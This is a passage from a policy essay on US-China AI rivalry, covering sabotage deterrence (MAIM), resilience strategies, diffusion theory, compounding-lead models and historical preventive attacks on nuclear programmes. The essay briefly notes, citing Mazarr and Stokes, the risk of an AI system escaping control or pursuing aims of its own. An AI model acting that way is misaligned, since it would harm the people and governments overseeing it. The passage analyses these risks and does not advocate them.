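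MAIM also rests on the fear that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. Fearon, whose model of war appeared earlier, rejects this in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a disarming strike would be enormously complex and that nobody could test it properly beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep their controls off any network. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in or carried into a port by an undersea drone. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that lost the AI race would still be very hard to conquer, so it would have much less reason to attack before losing.

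Mueller cautions that peace depends on what leaders believe. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail. Fearon considers a deliberate first strike unlikely but worries that fear on both sides could make a crisis more dangerous. He proposes making nuclear forces harder to destroy, which reassures their owner without threatening the other side's forces.

### Resilience instead of threats

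Mazarr would apply the same remedy much more widely. He calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would let one country impose its will on the rest. The dangers he has in mind are smaller and more varied. A terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen, for example, or an AI system might escape control and cause harm. Bombing another country's data centres would do little about either. The strategy has four elements:

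- Restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would be more open about what they were doing, work together on dangers such as biological terrorism, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others.
- Intelligence. Each government would learn as much as possible about the other's progress, watch for misuse and loss of control, and improve its ability to identify who was behind an attack.
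- Continued investment. The United States would keep developing and applying AI so that it never fell so far behind that it became desperate.
- Resilience. Governments would disperse, conceal and defend AI facilities, and also protect essential services, strengthen cybersecurity and prepare people to cope when systems fail. They would keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to get away with it.

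Mazarr puts the most weight on the fourth. The last two would also reduce the fear of a sudden defeat, and with it the temptation to attack first.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND develop a related idea. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a huge and lasting advantage. Their strategy is inspired by the developments that steadied the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to get through the transition without a disaster, however AI develops, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

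In the bargaining model, MAIM would prevent a power shift, while resilience would make it smaller. The declining state in the four-year example attacked because its chance of winning a war was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If resilience kept that chance at one in three or better, and the state received the whole good in the first year, it would do at least as well by waiting as by attacking. A country therefore doesn't have to match its rival to have a good reason to stay at peace, as long as it is sure that falling behind won't leave it helpless.

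This gives China as much reason as the United States to become resilient. Mazarr judged in February 2026 that neither government was acting as if a decisive moment was close, and that most reports described Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition. There have since been signs of greater concern. Gunitsky (2026) notes in *We're all going to die?* that China's minister of state security wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Better defences could reduce such risks.

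Resilience has drawbacks too. Mueller points out that a country has to pay for most protection in advance, and that security measures can slow its AI development. The country also has a great deal to protect, and an attacker can choose whatever remains weak. Low odds of success may not deter an attacker if each attempt is cheap. A missile strike is expensive and dangerous, but a government might attempt a hundred cyberattacks, hoping that one would work.

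*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a selfish reason to pay for resilience. In its scenarios, AI accidents are routine, and a country that handles them slightly better than its rivals may build up a decisive competitive advantage over time. That advantage would help to cover the cost of resilience, but it also means that resilience could itself create a lead. Missile defences raised a similar problem with nuclear weapons. A country that could shield itself from missiles might feel freer to strike first, which is partly why the superpowers agreed to limit such defences in 1972.

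The two strategies conflict most directly over whether to protect AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want the projects to remain somewhat vulnerable so that rivals can stop a bid for dominance, while Mazarr wants them to survive an attack. Mueller observes that a country cannot get the full benefit of both protection and vulnerability.

Governments could reduce the conflict by being selective about what they protect. Protecting submarines, power stations and hospitals makes it less frightening to fall behind, but doesn't take away a rival's power to interfere with an AI project. Fortifying data centres does, and it could shelter the kind of project that other countries fear. Data centres still need some protection, since a company that foreign spies can easily rob is also exposed to criminals and terrorists. But a government that fortified its data centres first and its essential services later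 would give its rivals the most reason to worry.

### How much the two sides would have to agree

The Rideout strategy needs the least agreement. The United States and China could each carry out most of it alone, whatever the other decided. But unless they explained what they were doing, each government might wonder whether the other was preparing to survive an attack or to start one.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but even these would require some shared understandings. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, lists a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat among the conditions for deterrence. It finds that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions. The threatened country also has to believe that it will be left alone if it stays behind the line, or it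 gains nothing by holding back. Both governments also need some common idea of how much sabotage the victim would tolerate before treating it as war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become more accepting of sabotage as officials recognise what superintelligence could do, but a country might be sabotaged before its government has accepted the new norm.

More stable forms of MAIM would require much more. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest multilateral talks on red lines, checks on the location of chips, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They hope the threat of sabotage will push governments towards these measures, because each would rather inspect the other's projects than live through an uncontrolled race. With these measures in place, the two countries would have transition rules that limit how they develop AI, provide ways to check compliance and include a penalty for breaking the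 limits.

From the start, Resilient Equilibrium includes a promise not to attack AI projects. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and sees this one as a foundation for further measures. But the promise mostly protects the country that is ahead, so the other would want something in return, and the negotiations would soon resemble those over a broader agreement.

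Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, makes a much shorter proposal: governments would publicly agree that any party that broke an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than it had gained. Manheim thinks this would strengthen other agreements without any extra mechanisms. It might help if others caught a cheat early, but a country that had already gained a decisive advantage would be the hardest to punish.

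A conditional promise could combine the two approaches. Neither country would attack the other's AI projects as long as both kept people in charge of AI research and let inspectors confirm it. The leader would gain protection in exchange for restraint. The follower would get better information from inspectors than from its spies, and it could still resort to sabotage if the leader broke the terms. Both governments would find this promise easier to make before either was close to a breakthrough. If one proposed it after its rival's breakthrough, the rival would probably see it as an ultimatum.

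## The view that no lead would be decisive

Some political scientists and economists expect that a lead in AI would give governments little power over each other. If they are right, governments would have little need for threats or promises of this kind. These scholars think a country becomes powerful by using a technology throughout its economy, which takes decades and happens faster in some countries than in others. The country with the best AI model might gain less from it than a rival that uses a slightly worse one in more factories, hospitals and army units.

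If this view is right, the transition needs no special rules. A power shift that takes decades gives states time to keep adjusting their bargains, as in the gradual version of Powell's model. Rivals can copy whatever works, and nuclear weapons protect the strongest of them in the meantime. Rules that governments write now might also fit the technology badly, as the plans for nanofactories did, and slow the spread of something useful.

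### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks the gains from general-purpose technologies come late, because other industries have to reorganise first, and are largest in the country that spreads the technologies most widely. In his view, spreading them depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant laboratories. He is arguing against an older idea that countries rise by dominating the newest industries, such as cotton in the 1780s or computer chips in the 1980s, and that the gains come early and go mainly to the inventor. Wellisz (2024), in a review of the book titled *Tomorrow's Electricity*, concludes that no single country can monopolise a general-purpose technology.

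Electricity shows why the payoff is slow. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass half until around 1920. The old factories had a single steam engine that drove every machine through long shafts. Replacing the engine with one big motor brought owners little benefit, so the large gains had to wait until they rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor.

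Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. He compares countries' productivity using GDP per head, industrial output per head, and total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and capital can't explain. He then looks at which country invented the key technologies, which spread them fastest, and which trained the most people to use them.

- Britain in the first Industrial Revolution. France had better elite schools of science and engineering. Britain had far more mechanics and millwrights, who brought iron machinery into one trade after another. Its big gains in productivity came decades after the famous inventions.
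- The United States and Germany in the second. Germany dominated the new chemical industry, especially dyes. The United States was behind in chemicals but spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through most of its manufacturing, and it became the leading economy.
- Japan and the United States in the third. By the late 1980s Japanese companies sold about half of the world's computer chips, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. But American businesses adopted computers faster, and Japan's productivity growth almost stopped in the 1990s.

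Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head, published in 1982, show how slowly the first two changes happened. They set Britain's level in 1900 at 100.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 16 | 64 | 100 |
| United States | 4 | 9 | 21 | 69 |
| Germany | 8 | 8 | 15 | 52 |
| France | 9 | 9 | 20 | 39 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| India | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

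The Japanese case is the most useful of the three because the older theory made a clear prediction about it that failed. But factors other than diffusion could also explain the outcomes. Japan's property and stock markets collapsed around 1990 and left its banks in trouble for a decade, and the United States of 1900 had a huge domestic market and plenty of coal and iron. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors from that of diffusion.

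Productivity is also an imperfect guide to who can threaten whom. Germany's GDP per head in 1913 was about three quarters of Britain's, yet Germany was strong enough to fight Britain, France and Russia for four years.

### What Britain's lead did to other countries

Britain led the world in industry for most of a century, and no European power went to war to stop it. Britain and France fought for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, but over the French Revolution and Napoleon's conquests. Europe then had no general war until 1914, though the great powers fought several smaller ones. Exhaustion and regular diplomacy probably did more for that peace than Britain's industrial lead did.

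Still, other countries could easily tolerate Britain's lead. On Bairoch's figures, British industrial output per head grew only about 1 per cent a year faster than France's between 1750 and 1860. Britain also kept a small army, so its neighbours had little reason to fear an invasion. And its technology spread despite British law, which forbade skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning in Derbyshire, memorised the designs and left for the United States in 1789.

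Outside Europe the same lead was decisive. China made about 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 1830, roughly three times Britain's share, by Bairoch's estimates. Ten years later a British expedition with a few armed steamships was defeating Chinese forces along the coast and up the rivers. China had to give up Hong Kong and open five ports to British trade. India, which Britain already largely controlled, lost most of its textile industry to British competition. By a common estimate, Europeans controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914.

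So slow diffusion doesn't prevent domination. The countries that adopted the new machines were fairly safe from one another, but many countries that didn't adopt them lost their independence. Ding's theory is about which great power becomes the strongest, and it gives a country with no prospect of keeping up little reason to think it would be safe.

### Five ways AGI could turn into power

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies similar reasoning to AI in the center's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He supposes that AGI exists or is about to, and asks what the United States or China could do with it. He argues that it wouldn't bring dominance automatically, because a government would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and this might sometimes prove unworkable.

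Stokes describes five mechanisms through which either country could gain or lose power, and argues that all of them have limits. Some of the limits are easy to see:

- Faster economic growth. AGI could do a great deal of work, but it would need chips, electricity and machines. A new chip factory takes years to build, however clever its designers.
- Influence over information. People abroad might come to depend on one country's AI for news and advice. They can avoid this if they have good alternatives, including free ones.
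- New military capabilities. A better weapon is of little use until factories make it in quantity and soldiers learn to fight with it.
- Loss of control. An AI system that pursued aims of its own could hurt the country that built it first, so arriving early may be a disadvantage.
- Political effects at home. Mass unemployment or unrest could weaken the leader just as its technology improved.

The last two could turn a lead into a weakness, a possibility that most accounts of an AI race leave out. But Stokes also advises the United States to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. To Beijing, officials who followed this advice would look much like officials who thought the lead would be decisive.

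### Why nuclear deterrence might survive

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues goes further on the military side. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945 a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that used AGI to become many times richer than a nuclear-armed rival still couldn't safely invade it.

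Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size and strength. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

The leader could escape this only with a nearly perfect first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Suppose a strike has to destroy 100 launchers and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent for each launcher, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one survives. This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but an attacker that got into the command network might disable many at once. Fearon answers that the outage would probably be temporary, so the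 attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

The defender could also change its forces. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon mentions a simpler precaution. If AI made submarines visible in the oceans, governments could move them to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where enemy ships can't follow.

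This is a strong argument against the idea that AGI would let one nuclear power conquer another, but it has three gaps. First, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the others would need an ally willing to risk nuclear war for them. Second, deterrence is weaker when a country's survival is not at stake, and Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Third, countermeasures take time to build, and he allows that faster progress in AI could be more destabilising because it raises the risk of panic.

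### The case for a compounding lead

Unlike a steam engine, AI could help to build its own successors, so a small head start might compound. The leader could then use its systems to run factories, design weapons and earn the money for more chips. People who expect this think the older cases are a poor guide, because adoption was slow when people had to learn to use each new machine. An AI system that can do an engineer's job could do much of the work of adoption itself.

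The doubling formula that applied to Gubrud's factories also shows what a lead of six months in AI would be worth:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.19 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

A six-month lead makes the leader 19 per cent more capable than its rival if capability doubles every two years, a gap the rival could offset with more soldiers or better training. If capability doubles every three months, the same six-month lead makes the leader four times as capable.

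In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) cites an estimate that recent improvements in AI software are equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. Automating AI research might shorten the doubling time to one or two months.

The change could also be easy to miss if the lead is measured in months. Suppose two countries are six months apart and both double their capability every six months, so the leader is ahead by 2 to 1. The leader then automates its research and starts doubling every two months. Its rival reaches the same point six months later, but by then the leader has doubled three times and is ahead by 8 to 1, even though the gap is still six months.

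Software capability isn't the same as power. An AI system with four times the effective computing power may be only somewhat better at most jobs, and it doesn't give its owner four times as many ships. Sytsma therefore also models the economy, with two rival blocs competing and the leader starting with a lead of three months to two years. The model tracks the quality of each bloc's AI, how widely the bloc uses it, and how much hardware it has. Better AI encourages wider use, which provides lessons that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

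Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with very different assumptions. The gap between leader and follower eventually closed in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, and 96 per cent of those involved AI that sped up its own improvement.

These shares are a poor guide to how likely such an outcome is. The setting for self-improvement varied evenly from −0.30, where a technological gap tends to close, to 0.50, where the gap reinforces itself. Five eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the simulations had a self-reinforcing lead built in from the start. Among the other 1,500 or so, the gap closed in more than half, and only 82 ended with a hundredfold difference. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. It does show that much of the dispute depends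 on whether AI will speed up AI research enough for the leader to advance faster than others can copy it.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months.

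Estimates of the gap in percentages sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

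The two kinds of estimate conflict less than they seem to, because the same gap can be expressed as four months, seven months or 5 per cent. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months and 8 index points behind the best closed ones since January. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months. Top scores are above 160, so 8 points is also about 5 per cent of the top score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, explains part of the difference. Capability rises in jumps as models are released, so the answer depends on whether an analyst compares the trailing model with the next model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend.

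A gap of four to nine months is small by the standards of the Industrial Revolution, and China has kept it small with far less money. According to the AI Index, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. China has stayed close partly because its companies publish many of their best models, so an advance by one helps the others. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers. Some Chinese companies also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and DW notes that China's progress has brought accusations of intellectual property theft.

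Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it, and it works only while outsiders can use the leader's best models. American companies already have stronger models than they have released, so comparisons of public models probably understate their lead. If these companies kept their best models for their own research, their rivals would have less to copy just as the leaders sped up.

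Ahmed blames export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation for China's difficulties. CFR adds that the gap may be widening because American companies are using AI to develop their next models faster. That is the first step of the compounding argument, but it does not yet prove the rest, since Chinese companies can use AI in the same way, although they have fewer chips.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

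Stokes concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also describes two diverging national strategies, and links China's open models to its strength in industry. Consistent with this, China's State Council called in August 2025 for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027. China also installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web.

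Some Chinese companies do have larger ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of building superintelligence. The Chinese government seems to care more about putting AI to use, but it could change its mind quickly if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

If Ding is right, China's emphasis on adoption is the better strategy, and a seven-month American lead in models hardly matters. CFR similarly argues that the two countries leading in frontier models won't necessarily gain the most economically. Ding thought the United States was better placed, though, because it has spread computer scientists more widely through its economy. If the compounding argument is right, China is concentrating on the wrong thing, and its leaders may discover this suddenly,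 which would be the most dangerous way to find out.

### What would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be how the gap between American and Chinese companies changes once AI does most of the work of AI research. If Chinese companies keep reaching each American level of capability about as soon as before, and progress hasn't sped up much, that would support the diffusion view. A growing gap in capability would count against it, even if the lag in months stayed constant. It would be just as informative to see whether rivals can keep up when American companies stop offering their best models to the public.

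Economic statistics will be slow to reveal a decisive lead. To open a hundredfold gap in twenty years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. Nothing close to that has happened between major economies, and even a 5-point difference lasting several years would be hard to explain if the technology were spreading in the ordinary way. The main military sign to watch is whether submarines and mobile missiles stay hard to find. If they become easier to find, governments won't announce it, but they may start building unusual numbers of decoys and new kinds of launcher.

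A follower that waits for the economic evidence could act too late. Sytsma tested what a follower could achieve if it acted only once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest measures, which slowed the leader's research and limited its hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-improving AI but in only 12 per cent of those with it. But acting too early could start a needless war.

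The earliest evidence will be inside a few companies, which can measure how much AI speeds up their research. Outsiders mostly have to guess. Requiring the companies to report this figure would be a small burden, and people who expect slow diffusion would have no reason to oppose it.

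## Do states attack when a rival is about to pull ahead?

A government that expects to fall behind may have a reason to attack, but it won't necessarily do so. The case for early rules is much stronger if governments often act on this fear. People who want one coalition to lead need its rivals to let that happen. MAIM depends more narrowly on a rival being willing to sabotage a project and the victim tolerating it without going to war. Whether governments attack out of this fear matters even to people who think no lead will be decisive, because a government could attack in the mistaken belief that one would be.

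A state might attack to stop a rival from getting ahead or, if it already leads, to stop the rival from catching up. Most of the historical cases involve states that were already ahead.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would not last. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic" they would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it could threaten them.

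The monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. The US government later released these figures for its stockpile:

| End of year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

In early 1947 none of America's atomic bombs was ready to use. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and only about thirty bombers could carry them. The stockpile grew quickly after the spring of 1948, when tests proved designs that needed less uranium and plutonium.

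Even with the larger stockpile, the United States could not be sure of victory. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. But it did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing rapidly into Western Europe and the Middle East.

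Some prominent people still wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order Soviet forces out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to destroy Soviet cities if they stayed.

People still dispute what the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and threaten war if it refused. In November 1948 newspapers reported that he had told a student conference the West should fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Russell replied that he had urged a threat, not an immediate attack. In the 1950s he denied that he had ever supported preventive war. But when the BBC's John Freeman asked him in 1959 whether he had, he said that it was entirely true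 and that he did not repent of it. He had hoped the Russians would give way, but accepted that nobody can make such a threat without being ready to carry it out.

Ray Perkins, a philosopher who studied the episode, defends Russell by arguing that the threat was conditional. That fairly describes what Russell wanted, but his policy would have led to a preventive war if the Soviet Union had refused.

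### Why Truman did not attack

President Truman had military reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by occupying much of Europe. Truman also disliked the atomic bomb. In July 1948 he told advisers that it wasn't a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. In a 1950 broadcast he called preventive war "the weapon of dictators".

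American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

This fits the bargaining model, since war would have been very destructive, the bombs would not have won it quickly, and the power shift seemed years away. The monopoly is therefore good evidence that a government can let a temporary advantage go. But we can infer little from it about what a government would do with an advantage it believed to be decisive, because the people who planned the attack did not think they had one.

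The years just after the monopoly are in some ways a harder test. At the end of 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. This advantage was larger than it had been for most of the monopoly, and it was clearly going to shrink. Calls for war grew louder. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said Americans should be willing to become "aggressors for peace". The air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he boasted that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

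Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously than Truman had. In his 1953 letter to Dulles about the cost of the arms race, he wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". But late in 1954 his administration formally rejected preventive war. Neither president attacked, although both had considered it when conditions were good for an attack.

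Soviet spies told Stalin about the American bomb project while the two countries were still allies against Germany, so he knew that the United States was about to pull ahead. He responded with a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. But he had no practical way to attack laboratories in New Mexico, and he needed American help in the war, so his restraint is weak evidence of how a follower with the means to strike would behave.

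### What the monopoly won

The monopoly gave the United States little control over Soviet behaviour. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped in 1945 that the bomb would make the Soviet government easier to deal with. When he met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London that September, Molotov joked about the bomb and conceded almost nothing. By the end of 1948 communist governments ran Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia.

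Stalin was also willing to risk a confrontation over Berlin. In June 1948 his forces closed the roads, railways and canals to the western part of the city. Truman sent about sixty B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but these aircraft lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

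Soviet forces didn't shoot down the transport planes, and fear of the bomb may have been one reason. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concluded that the American monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force. But he thought it also made Stalin less willing to compromise, because a concession might have looked like fear. A country that expects a lead in AI to bring its rivals to the negotiating table could likewise find them less willing to compromise.

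### China, Iraq and Iran

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials discussed air strikes and raids by agents from Taiwan. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

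The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch in Washington how the United States would react to such an attack. China already had a small number of bombs but could not have delivered one to Moscow by missile. The Americans discouraged the idea. The Soviet Union did not strike, and China agreed to border talks that autumn. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders were preparing an attack or trying to frighten China into negotiating, which the threat seems to have done.

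On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had begun to operate. The attack was clearly preventive, since Iraq was years away from a bomb. Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret effort to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned how large that effort had become only after the Gulf War of 1991. A Belfer Center brief on attacks against nuclear programmes warns that bombing can drive a programme underground in this way and leave outsiders with a false sense of security.

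The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were also preventive in the sense used here, although Israel called its attack pre-emptive. American intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The Pentagon estimated that the damage had set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years. But international inspectors lost access to the sites and could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

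The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The second war is harder to classify because the countries had fought so recently, but it suggests that the first attacks had not ended the attackers' fears. During the war, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was retaliating, not trying to stop an AI project, but its choice of targets makes an attack meant to stop one easier to imagine.

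Beyond Nuclear International's *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Israel, Iran and Iraq as countries that have attacked nuclear sites. At least four countries have also captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national weapons programmes.

The countries attacked in the cases above were regional powers without nuclear weapons. Americans also considered striking the Soviet Union and China, but no attack came, even though neither country had the bomb for most of that time. So fear of nuclear retaliation can't fully explain the restraint. Both countries were too big to disarm with a few air raids, and an attack on either could have started a long war.

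### What the studies have found

A few famous cases can mislead, so researchers have tried to collect every case. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They looked at pairs of countries year by year to find what distinguished the pairs in which this happened.

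They found that an attack was more likely when the two countries had already fought each other, when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. States were willing to accept severe consequences if they thought a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

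The study seems to give reason to worry about the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal, but two of its features limit how far it applies to them. It counts attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out, and governments consider attacks much more often than they make them. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that actual attacks are relatively rare. The study also concerns countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so its finding that retaliation did not deter attackers is about conventional retaliation, mostly from weaker states.

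Researchers use formal models to study when an attack would make sense. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, starts from the observation that most large, fast power shifts come from a decision to build weapons rather than from economic growth that nobody controls. If a rival could see that decision clearly, it could threaten to attack, and the threat would usually prevent the investment, avoiding both the power shift and a war.

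When a state can build a weapon in secret, it may hope to finish before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion. If a government would lose ten times as much from a rival's finished weapon as from attacking to prevent it, it has reason to attack whenever it thinks the chance that the rival is building one is above one in ten. If it attacks at just over that level of suspicion, almost nine out of ten of its targets won't be building one. Debs and Monteiro conclude that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that aren't arming. They apply their model to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the United States found no active nuclear weapons programme.

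*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, models how the incentive to attack changes over time. One state can invest in nuclear weapons, while the other gets only imperfect information about its efforts and progress. The observer has little reason to fight while the project seems far from success, and more as it seems to get closer. Whether a war happens therefore depends on intelligence estimates as well as on the project itself. Waiting can fail because the weapon may be finished earlier than the observer expects. The United States estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in 1949.

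In an earlier model, Bas and Coe found that a new military technology makes war more likely when the expected power shift is large, likely and lasting. In the model, such a war can occur before either state has the technology, when only one has it, or after both have it.

These results favour openness about AI, but only up to a point. A government that lets its rival see that it isn't automating AI research gives the rival less reason to attack on suspicion, but if it is automating that research, the same openness may show the rival when to attack. The Debs and Monteiro model is more hopeful because the builder expects the attack and so never starts building. That works for a project whose only use is military, but a government would find it much harder to give up research that also promises new medicines and faster growth.

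### Burdette and Demelash on AGI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most careful study of this question for AI. They identify four factors that affect whether a state attacks: the kind of power shift it expects, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The last factor includes the expectation that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting.

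These variables help to explain the historical cases, and they show where AI is uncertain:

| | United States and Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | Israel and Iraq, 1981 | United States and China, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected power shift | Large, but apparently years away | Very large for a small country | Disputed, and possibly large and fast |
| Chance that an attack works | Low, against a vast country with hidden sites | High against a single reactor | Low against many data centres |
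| Cost of attacking | Probably a war across Europe | Low | Possibly nuclear war |
| Belief that conflict is inevitable | Divided opinion | Strong | Not evident in official policy |

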